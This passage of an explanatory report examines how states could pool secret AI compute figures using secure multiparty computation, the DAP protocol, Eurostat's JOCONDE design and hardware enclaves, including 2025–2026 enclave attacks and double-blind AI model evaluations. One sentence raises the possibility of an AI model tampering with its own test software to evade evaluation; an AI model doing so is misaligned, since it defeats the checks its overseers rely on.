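DAP also has to wait for the document that specifies Prio3, which comes from the Crypto Forum Research Group of the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's research counterpart. The group has agreed on the text but was still revising it in August 2026, when it published draft 22. It plans to publish the specification as "informational", which does not make it an internet standard.

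The delay is mostly an inconvenience for Mozilla, because some revisions are incompatible with earlier ones and both operators have to upgrade together. Five contributors could pick one draft and keep using it. The years of public review would help them more than the official label, since a state is more likely to accept cryptography that its own experts and its rivals' experts have been able to examine. A published specification also lets each state write its own software for preparing shares instead of trusting someone else's.

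### Five contributors instead of millions of browsers

Geoghegan and colleagues state that DAP needs a large number of contributors to give reasonable privacy. A group of states has only a handful, compared with Firefox's millions, so B could learn a good deal about A from a correct total, as with the uneven payrolls in Boston. Splitting the figures into more reports would not help. If every data centre sent its own report, the servers might count 60 reports and treat the minimum as met, although the reports came from only five owners. The number of reports from each owner would also give a rough indication of its size.

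Rejection also works differently in a small group. When a Firefox report fails its check, the servers drop it, and the loss doesn't matter. In a group of five, if the servers dropped A's report and published a total for the other four, a second total that included A's corrected entry would reveal A's figure. The servers would have to stop at the first invalid report and publish nothing until all five were valid.

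A small group can keep out fake reports more easily. Anyone can install a browser, or pretend to be a thousand browsers, and flood the system with reports. Someone who knows the figures in the fake reports can subtract them from the total, which leaves each real user hidden among fewer others. DAP lets each operator decide whether to authenticate contributors, because many programs have no practical way to do so. Five states could register their signing keys, and the servers could require exactly one signed report from each.

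DAP can handle hundreds of millions of reports a week because it omits general calculations and protection against a dishonest server. A compute group with five reports a year hardly needs that speed, so it would gain nothing from those omissions. The group also wants threshold checks and anomaly flags, whereas DAP would reveal the total itself to whoever collects the result. It would do better to run a range check like Prio's inside a slower protocol that detects false results, such as SPDZ.

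### Who could run the servers

Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) says the company needed an independent, trustworthy partner and cites ISRG's excellent reputation. Mozilla and ISRG have separate staff, and each would lose its own users' trust if caught sharing data. That is probably a sufficient safeguard for browser statistics.

It would not be enough for compute figures. Both organisations are American, so the same government could pressure both, and a Chinese contributor would have to assume that it might. ISRG's *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta* also names as a backer Meta, which trains large AI models and would be an obvious contributor to a pool of firms. There is no sign that this funding has influenced the service, but Meta's competitors would ask about it. Operators can also lose their independence unintentionally, if they rent machines from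 the same cloud company or a spy breaks into both servers.

The problem looks solvable for firms in one country. An audit firm could run one server and a university or public institute could run the other, under a non-collusion agreement like the one the Boston team suggested.

States could try two neutral operators, such as the statistical office of a small country without a large AI industry and an international organisation based elsewhere. Each contributor would need to trust only one of them to keep its figure secret, but under DAP it would have to trust both to report the right total. Small countries depend on large ones for trade and defence, and an international organisation's staff come from its member states and may feel some loyalty to their own governments. Both operators would also need the skill to defend a server against the world's best intelligence services, which few statistical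 offices have ever had to do.

The alternative is to let the rivals run the servers themselves. If A and B each operate one, each company's figure is safe from the other because neither will give away its own share. Privacy then depends on the operators' mutual suspicion, whereas Firefox relies on its operators' reputations. C, D and E have less protection, since A and B might agree to pool their shares of the smaller members' figures, so each of the three would want a server of its own. This arrangement protects secrecy but seriously weakens DAP's other guarantee, because every operator now has a reason to falsify the total and holds the key that lets it forge its own proofs. It is workable only with a protocol such as SPDZ, and even then any operator could halt the calculation.

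## Government statistical offices: pooling data across borders

Governments have tried joint calculation across borders mostly through their statistical offices. The United Nations Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PET) Lab tested it on trade figures that were already public. Eurostat, the EU's statistical authority, commissioned a design and a small prototype for a shared service called JOCONDE (Joint On-demand Computation with No Data Exchange). Neither appears to have led to a regular statistic based on secret national data. But the JOCONDE design sets out in unusual detail who may start a calculation, who can stop it and who checks the software.

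### Trade figures that disagree

Italy records a shipment of clocks to the United States as an export, and the United States records it as an import, but the two figures often differ. The UN PET Lab lists these differences, called asymmetries, among its use cases. *The Economist*'s article on the Lab, excerpted by The Living Library, gives fraud, faulty record-keeping and innocent re-exporting as possible causes. Comparing the two figures is like comparing D's declared chips with its supplier's deliveries, except that both records come from governments.

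University College Dublin's *UN Launches First of its Kind ‘Privacy Lab’* names the US Census Bureau, Statistics Netherlands, Italy's statistical institute and Britain's Office for National Statistics as participants. OpenMined, a non-profit software developer that co-founded the Lab, adds Statistics Canada in *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics*. Work on the pilot began in 2021, before the Lab formally opened in January 2022.

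The trade figures were real and came from UN Comtrade, a public database. They covered goods such as wood pulp and clocks. Because the figures were public, anyone could check the answer and a leak would harm nobody.

The Lab set out to try several technologies. Network King (2022), summarising *The Economist*, mentions a test of MPC with a charity based in Oxford. IAPP's *UN launches PETs initiative for data anonymization* (2022) says the first pilots used differential privacy, which adds noise to results. *UN Global Expo Highlights UN Privacy-Enhancing Technology Lab Participation* (2022), from the Census Bureau's xD team, describes a demonstration in which researchers computed on trade data they could not see.

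OpenMined says the pilot showed how countries could identify asymmetries, but the participants do not seem to have published running times, costs or a list of the asymmetries they found. The Lab is still active. OpenMined invites new members and announced two Lab papers for the World Statistics Congress in October 2025, but this is not evidence of a working service.

Britain and the United States have since run a pilot that is closer to real use. The Government Digital Service's *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025) describes how it lets NHS England's disease registry and the US National Cancer Institute study very rare childhood tumours while NHS data stays under NHS control. Like a compute group, such a study has to protect a small number of cases that outsiders might recognise.

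### A shared service for Europe

European statistical offices already trust each other enough to exchange some raw records. Eurostat has worked on laws and computer systems for sharing data on individual businesses and trade, for example in the EuroGroups Register, which covers multinational companies.

Eurostat (2023) ranked data by risk and matched more revealing data with stronger safeguards. The data ranged from small survey samples through complete administrative records to the digital traces of a whole population. The safeguards ranged from one trusted organisation with a single key to a system in which the data holders run the servers themselves. A compute group has only five numbers to protect, but it would probably need the strongest option because of who would want to steal them.

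Cybernetica had used enclaves in an earlier project for Eurostat to produce statistics from mobile phone records. It also carried out JOCONDE, which was meant to serve many offices and many kinds of calculation. According to *Multi party secure private computing as a service*, this was because the cost of building separate systems could deter offices or push them towards weaker protection, and the systems might not work together.

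*JOCONDE D1.1 Usage Scenarios and System Requirements* (Talviste, Tali and colleagues, 2025) sets two test cases, one of which is to count the people who appear in both of two countries' population registers without revealing who they are. Each register has 50 million rows, with a person's name, sex, birth date and country of birth. Comparing every row in one register with every row in the other would take 2.5 × 10^15 comparisons, or about 4,000 years at the batch speed of Bogdanov's laboratory servers. The test case has a limit of 72 hours, so the servers need a shortcut, such as the encrypted identifiers in the Estonian student study.

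A harder version allows for differences in spelling, since a Köbler in Germany may be recorded as Koebler or Kobler in Italy. Encrypted identifiers don't help, because a small change in a name produces a completely different encrypted value. Talviste and colleagues allowed the prototype to run this version with weaker security, with the full system's speed estimated from the result.

The other test case counts foreign visitors from the records of three mobile phone companies. For each visitor, each company enters a row of digits, one per hour, with a 1 if its network detected the phone during that hour and a 0 if it didn't. A row covering six months has up to 4,320 digits. The servers merge the three rows, filter out border residents and long-term visitors, and release only totals and distributions, such as the number of nights people stayed.

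### Why JOCONDE uses both technologies

Each task uses at least three servers, and each server runs its MPC software inside an enclave. Tali (2025) lists this combination as a requirement that led Cybernetica to design a custom system.

Anyone who broke an enclave used without MPC could read every contributor's data. If each MPC server runs in its own enclave, breaking one enclave reveals only that server's shares. The enclaves also prevent operators from reading their own shares, so they cannot collude by pooling them, as they could with MPC alone. Attestation lets contributors check which program each server is running, which employers in Boston could not do.

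Talviste and colleagues require the data to stay secret even if two of the three servers collude or intruders break into two of them. If a server tampers with the calculation, the system must stop instead of delivering a false result, and it should preferably identify which server did it. They suggest using enclaves from different chip makers, so that one flaw does not expose every server. They also argue that physical access gives an attacker no meaningful advantage over remote administrator access. Later physical attacks on enclaves have put that claim in doubt.

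Their overall goal is to make the service at least as hard to breach as the organisation that supplied the data. This standard would be too low for compute figures, because a spy would get only one figure by breaching A's ministry but all five by breaching the joint service.

### A finished project with few published results

JOCONDE ran from April 2024 to March 2026. Cybernetica reports that it delivered a full specification and showed with a small prototype that the idea was feasible. The announcement omits the prototype's running times, its costs, and whether its test data were real or synthetic. Cybernetica says that all seven project reports are on Eurostat's website, but in June 2026 Eurostat's project page still listed the initial legal analysis as "under preparation" and had no test results. It is therefore unclear whether the prototype came close to the 72-hour target.

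The production system does not exist yet. Eurostat plans to procure it through follow-up projects.

### Who approves a calculation

An office that wants a statistic first writes a specification containing the program, each input's format, the deadlines, and the names of the contributors, server operators and recipients of the result. Every contributor and recipient must sign it before anyone uploads data, so any one of them can stop the task. By default, the organisation that manages the service must also approve it. *JOCONDE D4.1 System Specification and Architecture* (Tali, Kisand and colleagues, 2025) assumes this will be Eurostat. After approval, the server operators create new enclaves for that task alone.

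A compute group could use much the same procedure for its annual total, with an added safeguard against later totals that reveal a member's figure. In JOCONDE, only the parties to a task have to sign, so A, B, C and D could approve a later total that excludes E and subtract it from the earlier one to find E's figure. Eurostat could refuse such a request, but a compute group would need a rule against it or a veto for every member whose earlier figure might leak.

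JOCONDE's servers must also delete the inputs once a task ends. This limits the damage from a later break-in but also destroys evidence. If inspectors found next year that A had 700 units instead of 620, the group could not look up what A had entered. JOCONDE keeps permanent logs of who did what, but not the data. A compute group could keep a cryptographic commitment to each figure, which would prove what A had declared if A later opened it.

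### Who runs the machines and checks the code

Eurostat would appoint three independent organisations to run the default servers, but the contributors to a task could choose others, including themselves. Talviste (2025), in *MPC-as-a-service system for official statistics*, says contributors have the strongest control over their data if they run a server and use a protocol that withstands a malicious majority, such as SPDZ. Talviste and colleagues rely on operator incentives to keep any one server from halting the calculation. These incentives may be enough for public bodies in the EU, but probably not for rival powers.

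The audit rules also require considerable trust. Eurostat would appoint the auditor, who could read the logs and check that each task followed its agreement, but would review the system's software only if Eurostat delegated that job. The program for each statistic and the software for managing members and approvals must be public, but the software that processes the secret shares may be closed source.

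Statistical offices might reasonably rely on Eurostat to vet a supplier's code. Rival states would want their own experts to read all of the code, then use attestation to confirm that the servers were running the version they had read. They would also want a say in who audits the operator. Eurostat has authority because its members belong to the same union, and the states with the most AI compute have nothing comparable.

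### Agreeing on what to count

A JOCONDE specification fixes the number of columns in each table and the data type of each column. The contributor's software checks the table before upload, and the servers can run further checks on the hidden data. These checks would catch a word in a column of numbers, but they would not detect that C had counted only chips in use while D had also counted those in storage.

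The offices have to settle such differences beforehand. For the population registers, they need a common alphabet, common codes for a person's sex and a common date. In trade statistics, a shipment can look like a mismatch even when both offices record it correctly, because import values usually include freight and insurance but export values usually do not.

A compute group would need a common unit and cut-off date. If A counts its chips on 31 December and B counts on 31 March, 30 units that A sells to B in January will appear in both figures. The group must also decide whether to count chips in the state where they are located or the state whose company owns them. Otherwise A and B could both count a data centre that A's largest firm operates in B.

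The method used in the population register test could also find such overlaps. The members could enter lists of chip serial numbers, and the servers would reveal only how many appeared on more than one list. Serial numbers are easier to match than names because they have no alternative spellings. But the count would be only as accurate as the lists, and compiling a complete list would take far more work than reporting a total.

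### Whether a secret share is shared data

Opinions differ on whether a share of a person's record is itself personal data. If it is, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the server that receives it. Roseman Labs, a company that sells MPC software, argues in *Am I legally allowed to use sensitive data?* that the shares remain personal data because a majority of the data owners could collude to reconstruct the original. Before the GDPR took effect, Estonia's data protection authority had taken a more permissive view of the student study. Helminger and Rechberger (2022), in *Multi-Party Computation in the GDPR*, found little research on the question and proposed a test for assessing individual applications.

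JOCONDE's members remain responsible for complying with data protection rules even when the data is split into shares. An office may need a full impact assessment before it agrees to a task, which can be a lot of work. *ESTAT 2019.0232 Data Protection Impact Assessment* (Siil, Kubo and colleagues, 2021), written for the earlier phone-data project, is a 137-page scoping report. Cybernetica says JOCONDE's legal analysis concluded that the system "supports compliance", which is a narrower claim than saying the shares are anonymous.

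Laws on state secrets and trade secrets would matter more than the GDPR, which would have little bearing because a country's total AI compute is not personal data. An official in A who sent a share of the 620 to a foreign server might be breaking a secrecy law, even though the share alone reveals nothing. The members would have to agree that sending a share does not count as disclosure, and some might need to change their own laws. They would also have to protect the server operators from court orders to hand over shares.

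### Allies with a duty to be accurate

European statistical offices have to meet common standards of accuracy and independence, and none gains much by misreporting how many of its residents are also registered elsewhere. JOCONDE's design could therefore concentrate on keeping honest data secret. Its optional checks on hidden inputs look for malformed tables and for entries crafted to expose another contributor's data. These checks would usually miss a plausible understatement by a state subject to a compute cap.

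Comparing two countries' records, as the UN pilot did, could expose an understatement by A if A had imported its chips, because the exporting country would have its own record of the sale. It would not help with chips that A had made at home.

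## An enclave test with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

JOCONDE's design runs MPC inside enclaves, but an enclave on a single machine can also carry out a joint calculation without MPC. In 2024 OpenMined tried this with staff from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They wanted to find out whether one organisation could test another's AI model without either revealing its secrets to the other. The test used public stand-ins for both secrets and did not involve counting compute, but a group pooling compute statistics would follow much the same steps: agree on a program, check that an enclave is running it, and send in secret data.

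Testers want to keep their questions private, and developers want to protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a tester sends its questions through the developer's online service, the developer can read them and may train a later model on them, even by accident. To run the model on its own machines, the tester would need a copy of the weights, which few developers would share. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, argues that existing arrangements protect testers' secrets especially poorly.

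### How an enclave shuts out its host

The test ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, a feature that turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server usually runs many of them. The software that manages them, the hypervisor, can normally read and change everything in their memory. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), who work for a company in this field, explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* how the chip prevents this.

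A small separate processor on the chip creates a random key for each enclave when the enclave starts. The chip uses this key to encrypt whatever the enclave writes to memory, and decrypts the data only when it returns to the chip. The hypervisor has no access to the key, so it can't read any enclave memory it copies.

Encryption alone would not be enough, because the hypervisor could restore an old piece of encrypted memory without being able to read it. In the compute example, it could restore the running total from before A's 620 was added, making the result 380 instead of 1,000. The chip therefore checks the enclave's memory as the enclave uses it and signals an error if the hypervisor has swapped or moved anything.

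Outsiders also need to know which program the enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the software loaded into it. This hash is called a measurement and is 384 bits long in AMD's design. Changing the limit in a program from 900 to 1,100 would give a completely different measurement, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second program with the same measurement as the first.

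The chip then produces the attestation, a report that contains the measurement, and signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD built into that chip. Anyone can use AMD's certificates to check that the signature comes from a genuine AMD processor. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created and a random number chosen by the person requesting the report, which proves that the host is not showing an old one.

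A encrypts its figure with the public key in the report, so only the enclave it has checked can read the figure. If the report didn't include that key, a dishonest host could offer A a key of its own, and A could check a genuine report and still send its figure to the wrong place. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to send an AI model to an enclave. The developer's computer encrypts the model with a fresh key, then encrypts that key with the enclave's public key. It does this only after checking the signature and the measurement, so an unapproved program never receives a key.

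### The 2024 test

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic and the Institute each set up a server with PySyft, OpenMined's software for running approved programs on other people's private data. Anthropic's server held GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of its own models. The Institute's server held five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers, in place of a confidential test. The enclave combined the AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip with its own protected mode. Both organisations had to approve the connections between the three machines and change their firewall rules.

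Each side also supplied a mock version of its asset, with the right format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing either real asset. The researcher then submitted the code, with rules on what it could use, when it could run and who would get the result. Both organisations reviewed the code and the rules, could check the attestation themselves, and signed their approval. The servers sent the encrypted model and questions to the enclave, which ran the test, returned the result to the researcher and shut down. Both sides could check every action in a shared log.

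The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 per cent. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run and approving it.

The test showed that the sequence works from start to finish across two organisations' networks, but it did not show that either organisation would trust it with a real secret. OpenMined itself later concluded, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the test missed the "central milestone" because it used public assets.

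Trask and colleagues list other limits. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, which a developer would want to hide in a real model. Participants found the security information too technical and asked for something as simple as the padlock in a web browser. The test used only five rows on one chip, so it is weak evidence of how a full-sized test on many chips would go, where the timing of messages between chips might leak information about the model. The team had planned to assess participants' trust in the system and how long each organisation took to get internal permission, but gives no figures for either.

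### A second test, with real secrets

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of the same kind, with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside testers put confidential questions to a Gemini model in Google's cloud. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the enclave used an Intel processor with an H100. AVERI, an independent research institute, supplied questions from a safety test owned by MLCommons, an industry consortium. No AI model had processed these questions before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

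The testers had to accept some compromises. AVERI could not inspect all the code because rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and its expected measurements, but outsiders cannot rebuild an exact copy because each build includes Google's private signing keys. Google's own service also checked the attestation and signed the result.

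Google therefore owned the model, hosted the machine and vouched for the enclave, so the testers relied heavily on the one company that was not supposed to see their questions. That may be acceptable for a first trial between partners, but B is unlikely to send its compute figure to a machine that A hosts and vouches for.

### Adding the five figures

To compute their total in an enclave, the five contributors would first agree on a short program. It would accept one signed figure from each of them, check that each figure is between 0 and 1,023, publish the sum and erase everything else.

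They publish the source code, and each contributor builds the program on its own computers to find out what the measurement should be. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces the same file. Many ordinary builds aren't, for example because the build software inserts the date and time. Trask and colleagues point out in their 2026 report that without a reproducible build, contributors can see that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one. With a reproducible build, a single honest contributor can expose a swapped program by showing that its own measurement differs from the enclave's.

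The short program is the easy part of the review. Reviewers must also check that the operating system it runs on has no remote login and no unapproved way of sending data out. An administrator who could log in after the contributors had checked the attestation could change the program or copy the figures. The chip maker supplies the lowest layer of software and keeps its source code secret. Contributors have to trust that layer, although they can refuse an enclave that runs a version with known flaws.

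The host then starts the enclave. Each contributor sends the enclave a random number, receives the attestation, and checks the attestation with its own software. If everything matches, A encrypts its figure of 620 with the enclave's public key and sends it, and B, C, D and E do the same with theirs. The enclave decrypts the five figures, adds them and releases only the total of 1,000. For a threshold check, the program would compare the total with 900 and release only a yes.

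The enclave can also publish a final attestation that ties the total to hashes of the five submissions, so A can confirm that the enclave counted its figure. A would have to attach a long random number to its 620 before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash all 1,024 permitted figures and see which one matched.

A host that is also a contributor might try to rerun the program with a different figure of its own to narrow down what the others entered. This fails because a restarted enclave creates a new key and cannot decrypt messages encrypted for the old one. B would have to persuade the other four to submit their figures again.

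The host can still switch the machine off, and it carries all messages to and from the enclave. If A were the host, it could let its own copy of the result through and block everybody else's. In an MPC system without an honest majority, any server operator can do something similar, whereas with an enclave only the host can. The group would want a host with no stake in the result.

The British and American cancer registries use an enclave in nearly the same way. The Government Digital Service explains that each registry runs an approved query behind its own firewall, and the enclave decrypts the two subtotals and adds them. With only two contributors, each could find the other's subtotal by subtraction, so the system adds random noise to the sum and hides any result below five. If the designers scaled the noise in the usual way for counts, it typically changes a result by about one patient.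 This protects individual patients reasonably well, but each registry can still closely estimate the other's subtotal, which a group pooling compute statistics would need to keep secret. By October 2025 the pilot had not produced any real statistics, but it had cut the approval process from more than a year to about two months.

### What the protection costs in time and money

Adding five reports requires only an ordinary server processor with enclave support. The group would need a protected AI chip such as the H100 only if it wanted to run a large AI model. Checking the attestations would take far longer than computing the sum.

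Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost of a much more demanding task, running the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. They ran it on Amazon servers with and without an enclave, and compared both with an AI chip.

| | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 processor cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
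| No enclave, AI chip | 202 | $0.12 |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was about 10 per cent slower. It cost 2.2 times as much because Amazon's type of enclave needs a larger machine, part of which stays with the host. The AI chip was over 100 times faster, mainly because the enclave ran the language model on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the AI chip, but that is the factor for four cores without an enclave. Their prices give a factor of about 48 for the enclave.

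The reports on both of OpenMined's tests cite an overhead of less than 5 per cent for enclaves on the H100. Neither team measured this overhead. The 2026 report takes the figure from a blog post by NVIDIA, which sells the chip.

MPC would suit a yearly total just as well as an enclave. A threshold check under SPDZ would take several seconds between distant servers, while an enclave does it almost instantly, but a compute group could easily wait. The difference in speed becomes important with large sets of records or AI models. For private conversations with a language model, *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) found that the alternatives to enclaves either reduced answer quality or were several orders of magnitude slower.

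### More freedom to look for anomalies

An enclave can run almost any software, which matters more to a compute group than speed. In MPC, even division is computationally demanding, and designers have to simplify each rule to suit the protocol. In an enclave, the group could estimate each contributor's compute from its electricity use, chip purchases and building work, then flag any report that differed too much from the estimate.

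The group could have a language model inside the enclave check the purchase contracts and site lists that a secretariat would otherwise keep. The enclave would release a single flag and erase the documents.

Five contributors provide very little data for a complicated model to learn what a normal report looks like. A contributor could also word its documents to mislead a language model. If the model flagged D and the enclave had erased the evidence, D could not find out why, and nobody else could judge whether the flag was fair. The host can also observe how long the enclave takes over each step, so a program whose steps depend on the figures may reveal something about them. Adding five numbers, by contrast, takes the same steps whatever the numbers are.

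More code also takes longer to review. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, needed ten consultants and 100 person-days to examine Private AI Compute, a Google system that handles data from phone apps in protected machines. The review excluded the underlying platform, which is based on AMD's SEV-SNP. A program that adds five numbers would take much less time to review, but each state would probably want its own experts to review the operating system as well.

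### One machine to trust

Under SPDZ, A's figure stays secret as long as one server operator is honest, whereas an enclave used on its own has to decrypt all five figures in one processor to add them up.

Trask and colleagues argue in the 2026 report that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. According to Asad and colleagues, users of SEV-SNP must trust AMD not to have built in a back door, to keep its signing keys safe and to write firmware without exploitable flaws. They must also trust whoever holds the machine not to attack the hardware with special equipment. This account is more realistic for a compute group, because a host could break the enclave through such an attack without the chip maker's help, as researchers have already done.

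Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same calculation on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts most. If an AMD enclave and an Intel enclave both returned 1,000, the contributors could be more confident in the total. But each enclave would contain all five figures, so a spy would need to break into only one enclave to read them. JOCONDE avoids this problem by giving each enclave only a share of each figure.

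### Approving code that nobody may read

The program that computes a total can be public, but the group may want to keep an anomaly model secret, as the Estonian Tax Board did with its risk rules. If the code is secret, contributors can confirm that a program with a given measurement is running, but they have to take its owner's word for what the program does.

In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) proposes a way round this with two more enclaves. (The similarly named work by Schnabl and colleagues is about testing AI models.) Suppose a chip supplier has written a secret anomaly model for the group. One enclave builds the program and certifies that source code with a particular hash produces a program with a particular measurement. The other runs automatic checks on the source code and certifies the results for the same hash. When the anomaly model starts, contributors compare its measurement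 with the first certificate, then check that both certificates refer to the same source code. They learn that the running program passed the checks without seeing its code. The build and checking programs must be open to inspection, since otherwise contributors would again be relying on code that they can't examine.

Imamura tested the checking step by running Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes in Python code, inside an Intel enclave. A clean result from Bandit would not show that an anomaly model treats A and E alike. A mathematical proof that the program can never release more than one name would be far more useful. The design allows for such proofs, but someone would have to write them.

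The owner of the code can also run many checks and show only the good results. Imamura therefore recommends that users specify in advance which checks they require. A compute group's agreement should include these checks, along with the limit and the dates.

The 2026 Google test offers another option when only part of the code is secret. The owner reveals most of the program and redacts the rest. Software then confirms that the redacted parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out of the enclave. This helps prevent leaks, but the redacted code could still calculate the wrong answer.

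### Approved code, wrong answer

Attestation would not catch a mistake that all five contributors missed. If the approved program compared the total with 1,100 instead of 900, the measurement would match, the signature would be valid, and the enclave would report that the group was within its limit. As Asad and colleagues write, attestation proves which code the enclave loaded, not that the code is correct.

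The attestation also describes the program only as it was at the start. If a flaw let a specially written message take control of the running program, the original attestation would still look right. Trask and colleagues speculate that an AI model that tampered with its own test software would no longer match the attestation, and that the enclave would then halt. But Imamura points out that the usual measurements cover only the initial state, so detecting later changes requires an additional system that keeps measuring files as the program uses them.

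Like MPC, an enclave does not detect false figures. If A encrypts 500 instead of 620, the attestation still confirms that the enclave ran the approved program. The program could accept only figures signed by a meter or an auditor, since an enclave can easily check a signature. Some proposals would have AI chips sign records of their own work. The group would then have to decide whether to trust the chip or the auditor that signed the figure.

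## Attacks on server enclaves in 2025 and 2026: trusting the chip maker and the host

A contributor that sends its figure to an enclave relies on the chip to keep the host out and to sign truthful attestations. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers defeated one or both of these protections on server processors from Intel and AMD, and showed that an attacker could fake the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. Some attacks required brief physical access and cheap equipment, while others required only control of the server's software, which any host has.

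### What the researchers showed

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that breaks the secrecy of data in current Intel and AMD enclaves. On Intel processors, it also exposes the key that signs attestations. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that the attacker must control the operating system and have physical access to the server, but that the equipment costs less than $1,000 and the attack takes three minutes. Neither company has a hardware fix. The researchers recommend adding countermeasures to the software inside the enclave, but The Hacker News (2025) says these are likely to be expensive.

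De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, exploited the fact that memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's server enclaves keeps data secret but does not ensure that the processor reads the latest version. On TDX, Intel's enclave for whole virtual machines, they could read another user's protected memory and forge an attestation. The effect on AMD's enclaves was more limited. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install a device whose parts cost $159. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, a simple software patch is not feasible because the weakness is in the hardware.

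In January 2026, researchers at the German security institute CISPA disclosed StackWarp, an attack that needs no physical access. It lets a malicious host change what a program does inside an AMD enclave, and CISPA's *StackWarp* reports that the team also recovered a private key. AMD had released updates in July and October 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).

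In April 2026 ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, another software-only attack on AMD enclaves and a more serious one. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a malicious host could read and change protected memory and forge attestations, with a 100 per cent success rate. AMD has issued patches. XCA's *Mior* (2026), published in September by the project behind Fabricked, describes another software-only attack with much the same results.

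The remaining finding is that a contributor may check a genuine enclave's attestation and then unknowingly send its data to a different, compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and that none prevented this. The flaw affected several products, including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately. An IETF working group is now using formal verification, a mathematical check of a protocol's logic, while it writes a standard for such connections.

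Forged attestations are especially damaging. Suppose A hosts the compute group's enclave and has extracted an attestation key from an Intel processor. A could run any program on an ordinary computer and show the others a valid Intel signature for the program they approved. Their checks would succeed, and they would encrypt their figures for a machine that A can read. A would learn that B has 180, C 90, D 70 and E 40.

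A could also announce any total, but with limited benefit, because it could already lower the total by entering 500 instead of 620. Control over anomaly flags would be more useful, because A could suppress a flag against itself or make the enclave appear to have named D.

### Patches for software flaws, exclusions for physical ones

AMD fixed Fabricked before the researchers published it. The researchers reported it in August 2025, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware updates for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December. An enclave's attestation includes its firmware version, so contributors can refuse to send figures to a machine that lacks the update.

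Even so, anyone who had found the flaw independently could have used it for at least three months after AMD learned of it, and perhaps for much longer before that. A patch protects only later calculations, not figures that a host has already read. More flaws are likely. In August 2026 Intel (2026) released updates for TDX firmware flaws that it rated high severity.

Severity ratings can understate the risk to a compute group. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives StackWarp a score of 3.2 or 4.6 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system. The score is low partly because the attacker needs administrator privileges, but the host already has them, so this requirement does not protect the other contributors from the host.

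Intel relies on programmers to prevent some leaks. Researchers found that a malicious host could infer secrets by observing how a protected program uses resources it shares with other software. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responded that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance. This guidance is easy to follow for a program that adds five numbers but difficult for one that runs a large anomaly model.

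The makers offer much less against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because such attacks fall outside the protection it promises for its enclaves. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states the same position, and both companies later responded similarly to DDRop. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk to its chips.

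Server enclaves use weaker encryption partly because of speed and cost. Intel's early enclaves, designed for personal computers, protected at most 256 megabytes of memory, so they could use a stronger form. Server enclaves often cover terabytes, and Goodin explains that the stronger encryption would slow them down severely. Intel also says full protection would make servers considerably more expensive to own.

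A compute group would hardly notice that overhead. Five numbers and a short program need a tiny fraction of 256 megabytes, so the older kind of enclave would be large enough. But Intel has discontinued that kind, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), which also considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. The group could add software countermeasures to its own program with little overhead, but these would not protect the attestation key, which belongs to Intel's part of the system.

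Chip makers sometimes do more than they promise. In August 2026 AMD announced fixes for another physical attack (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, 2026), although it still described the attack as outside its threat model (the set of attacks that a product is meant to withstand). AMD's current firmware also checks for one kind of memory tampering when the machine starts and reports the result in the attestation, as Asad and colleagues explain. A treaty's members would benefit from such voluntary improvements, but the treaty could not rely on them.

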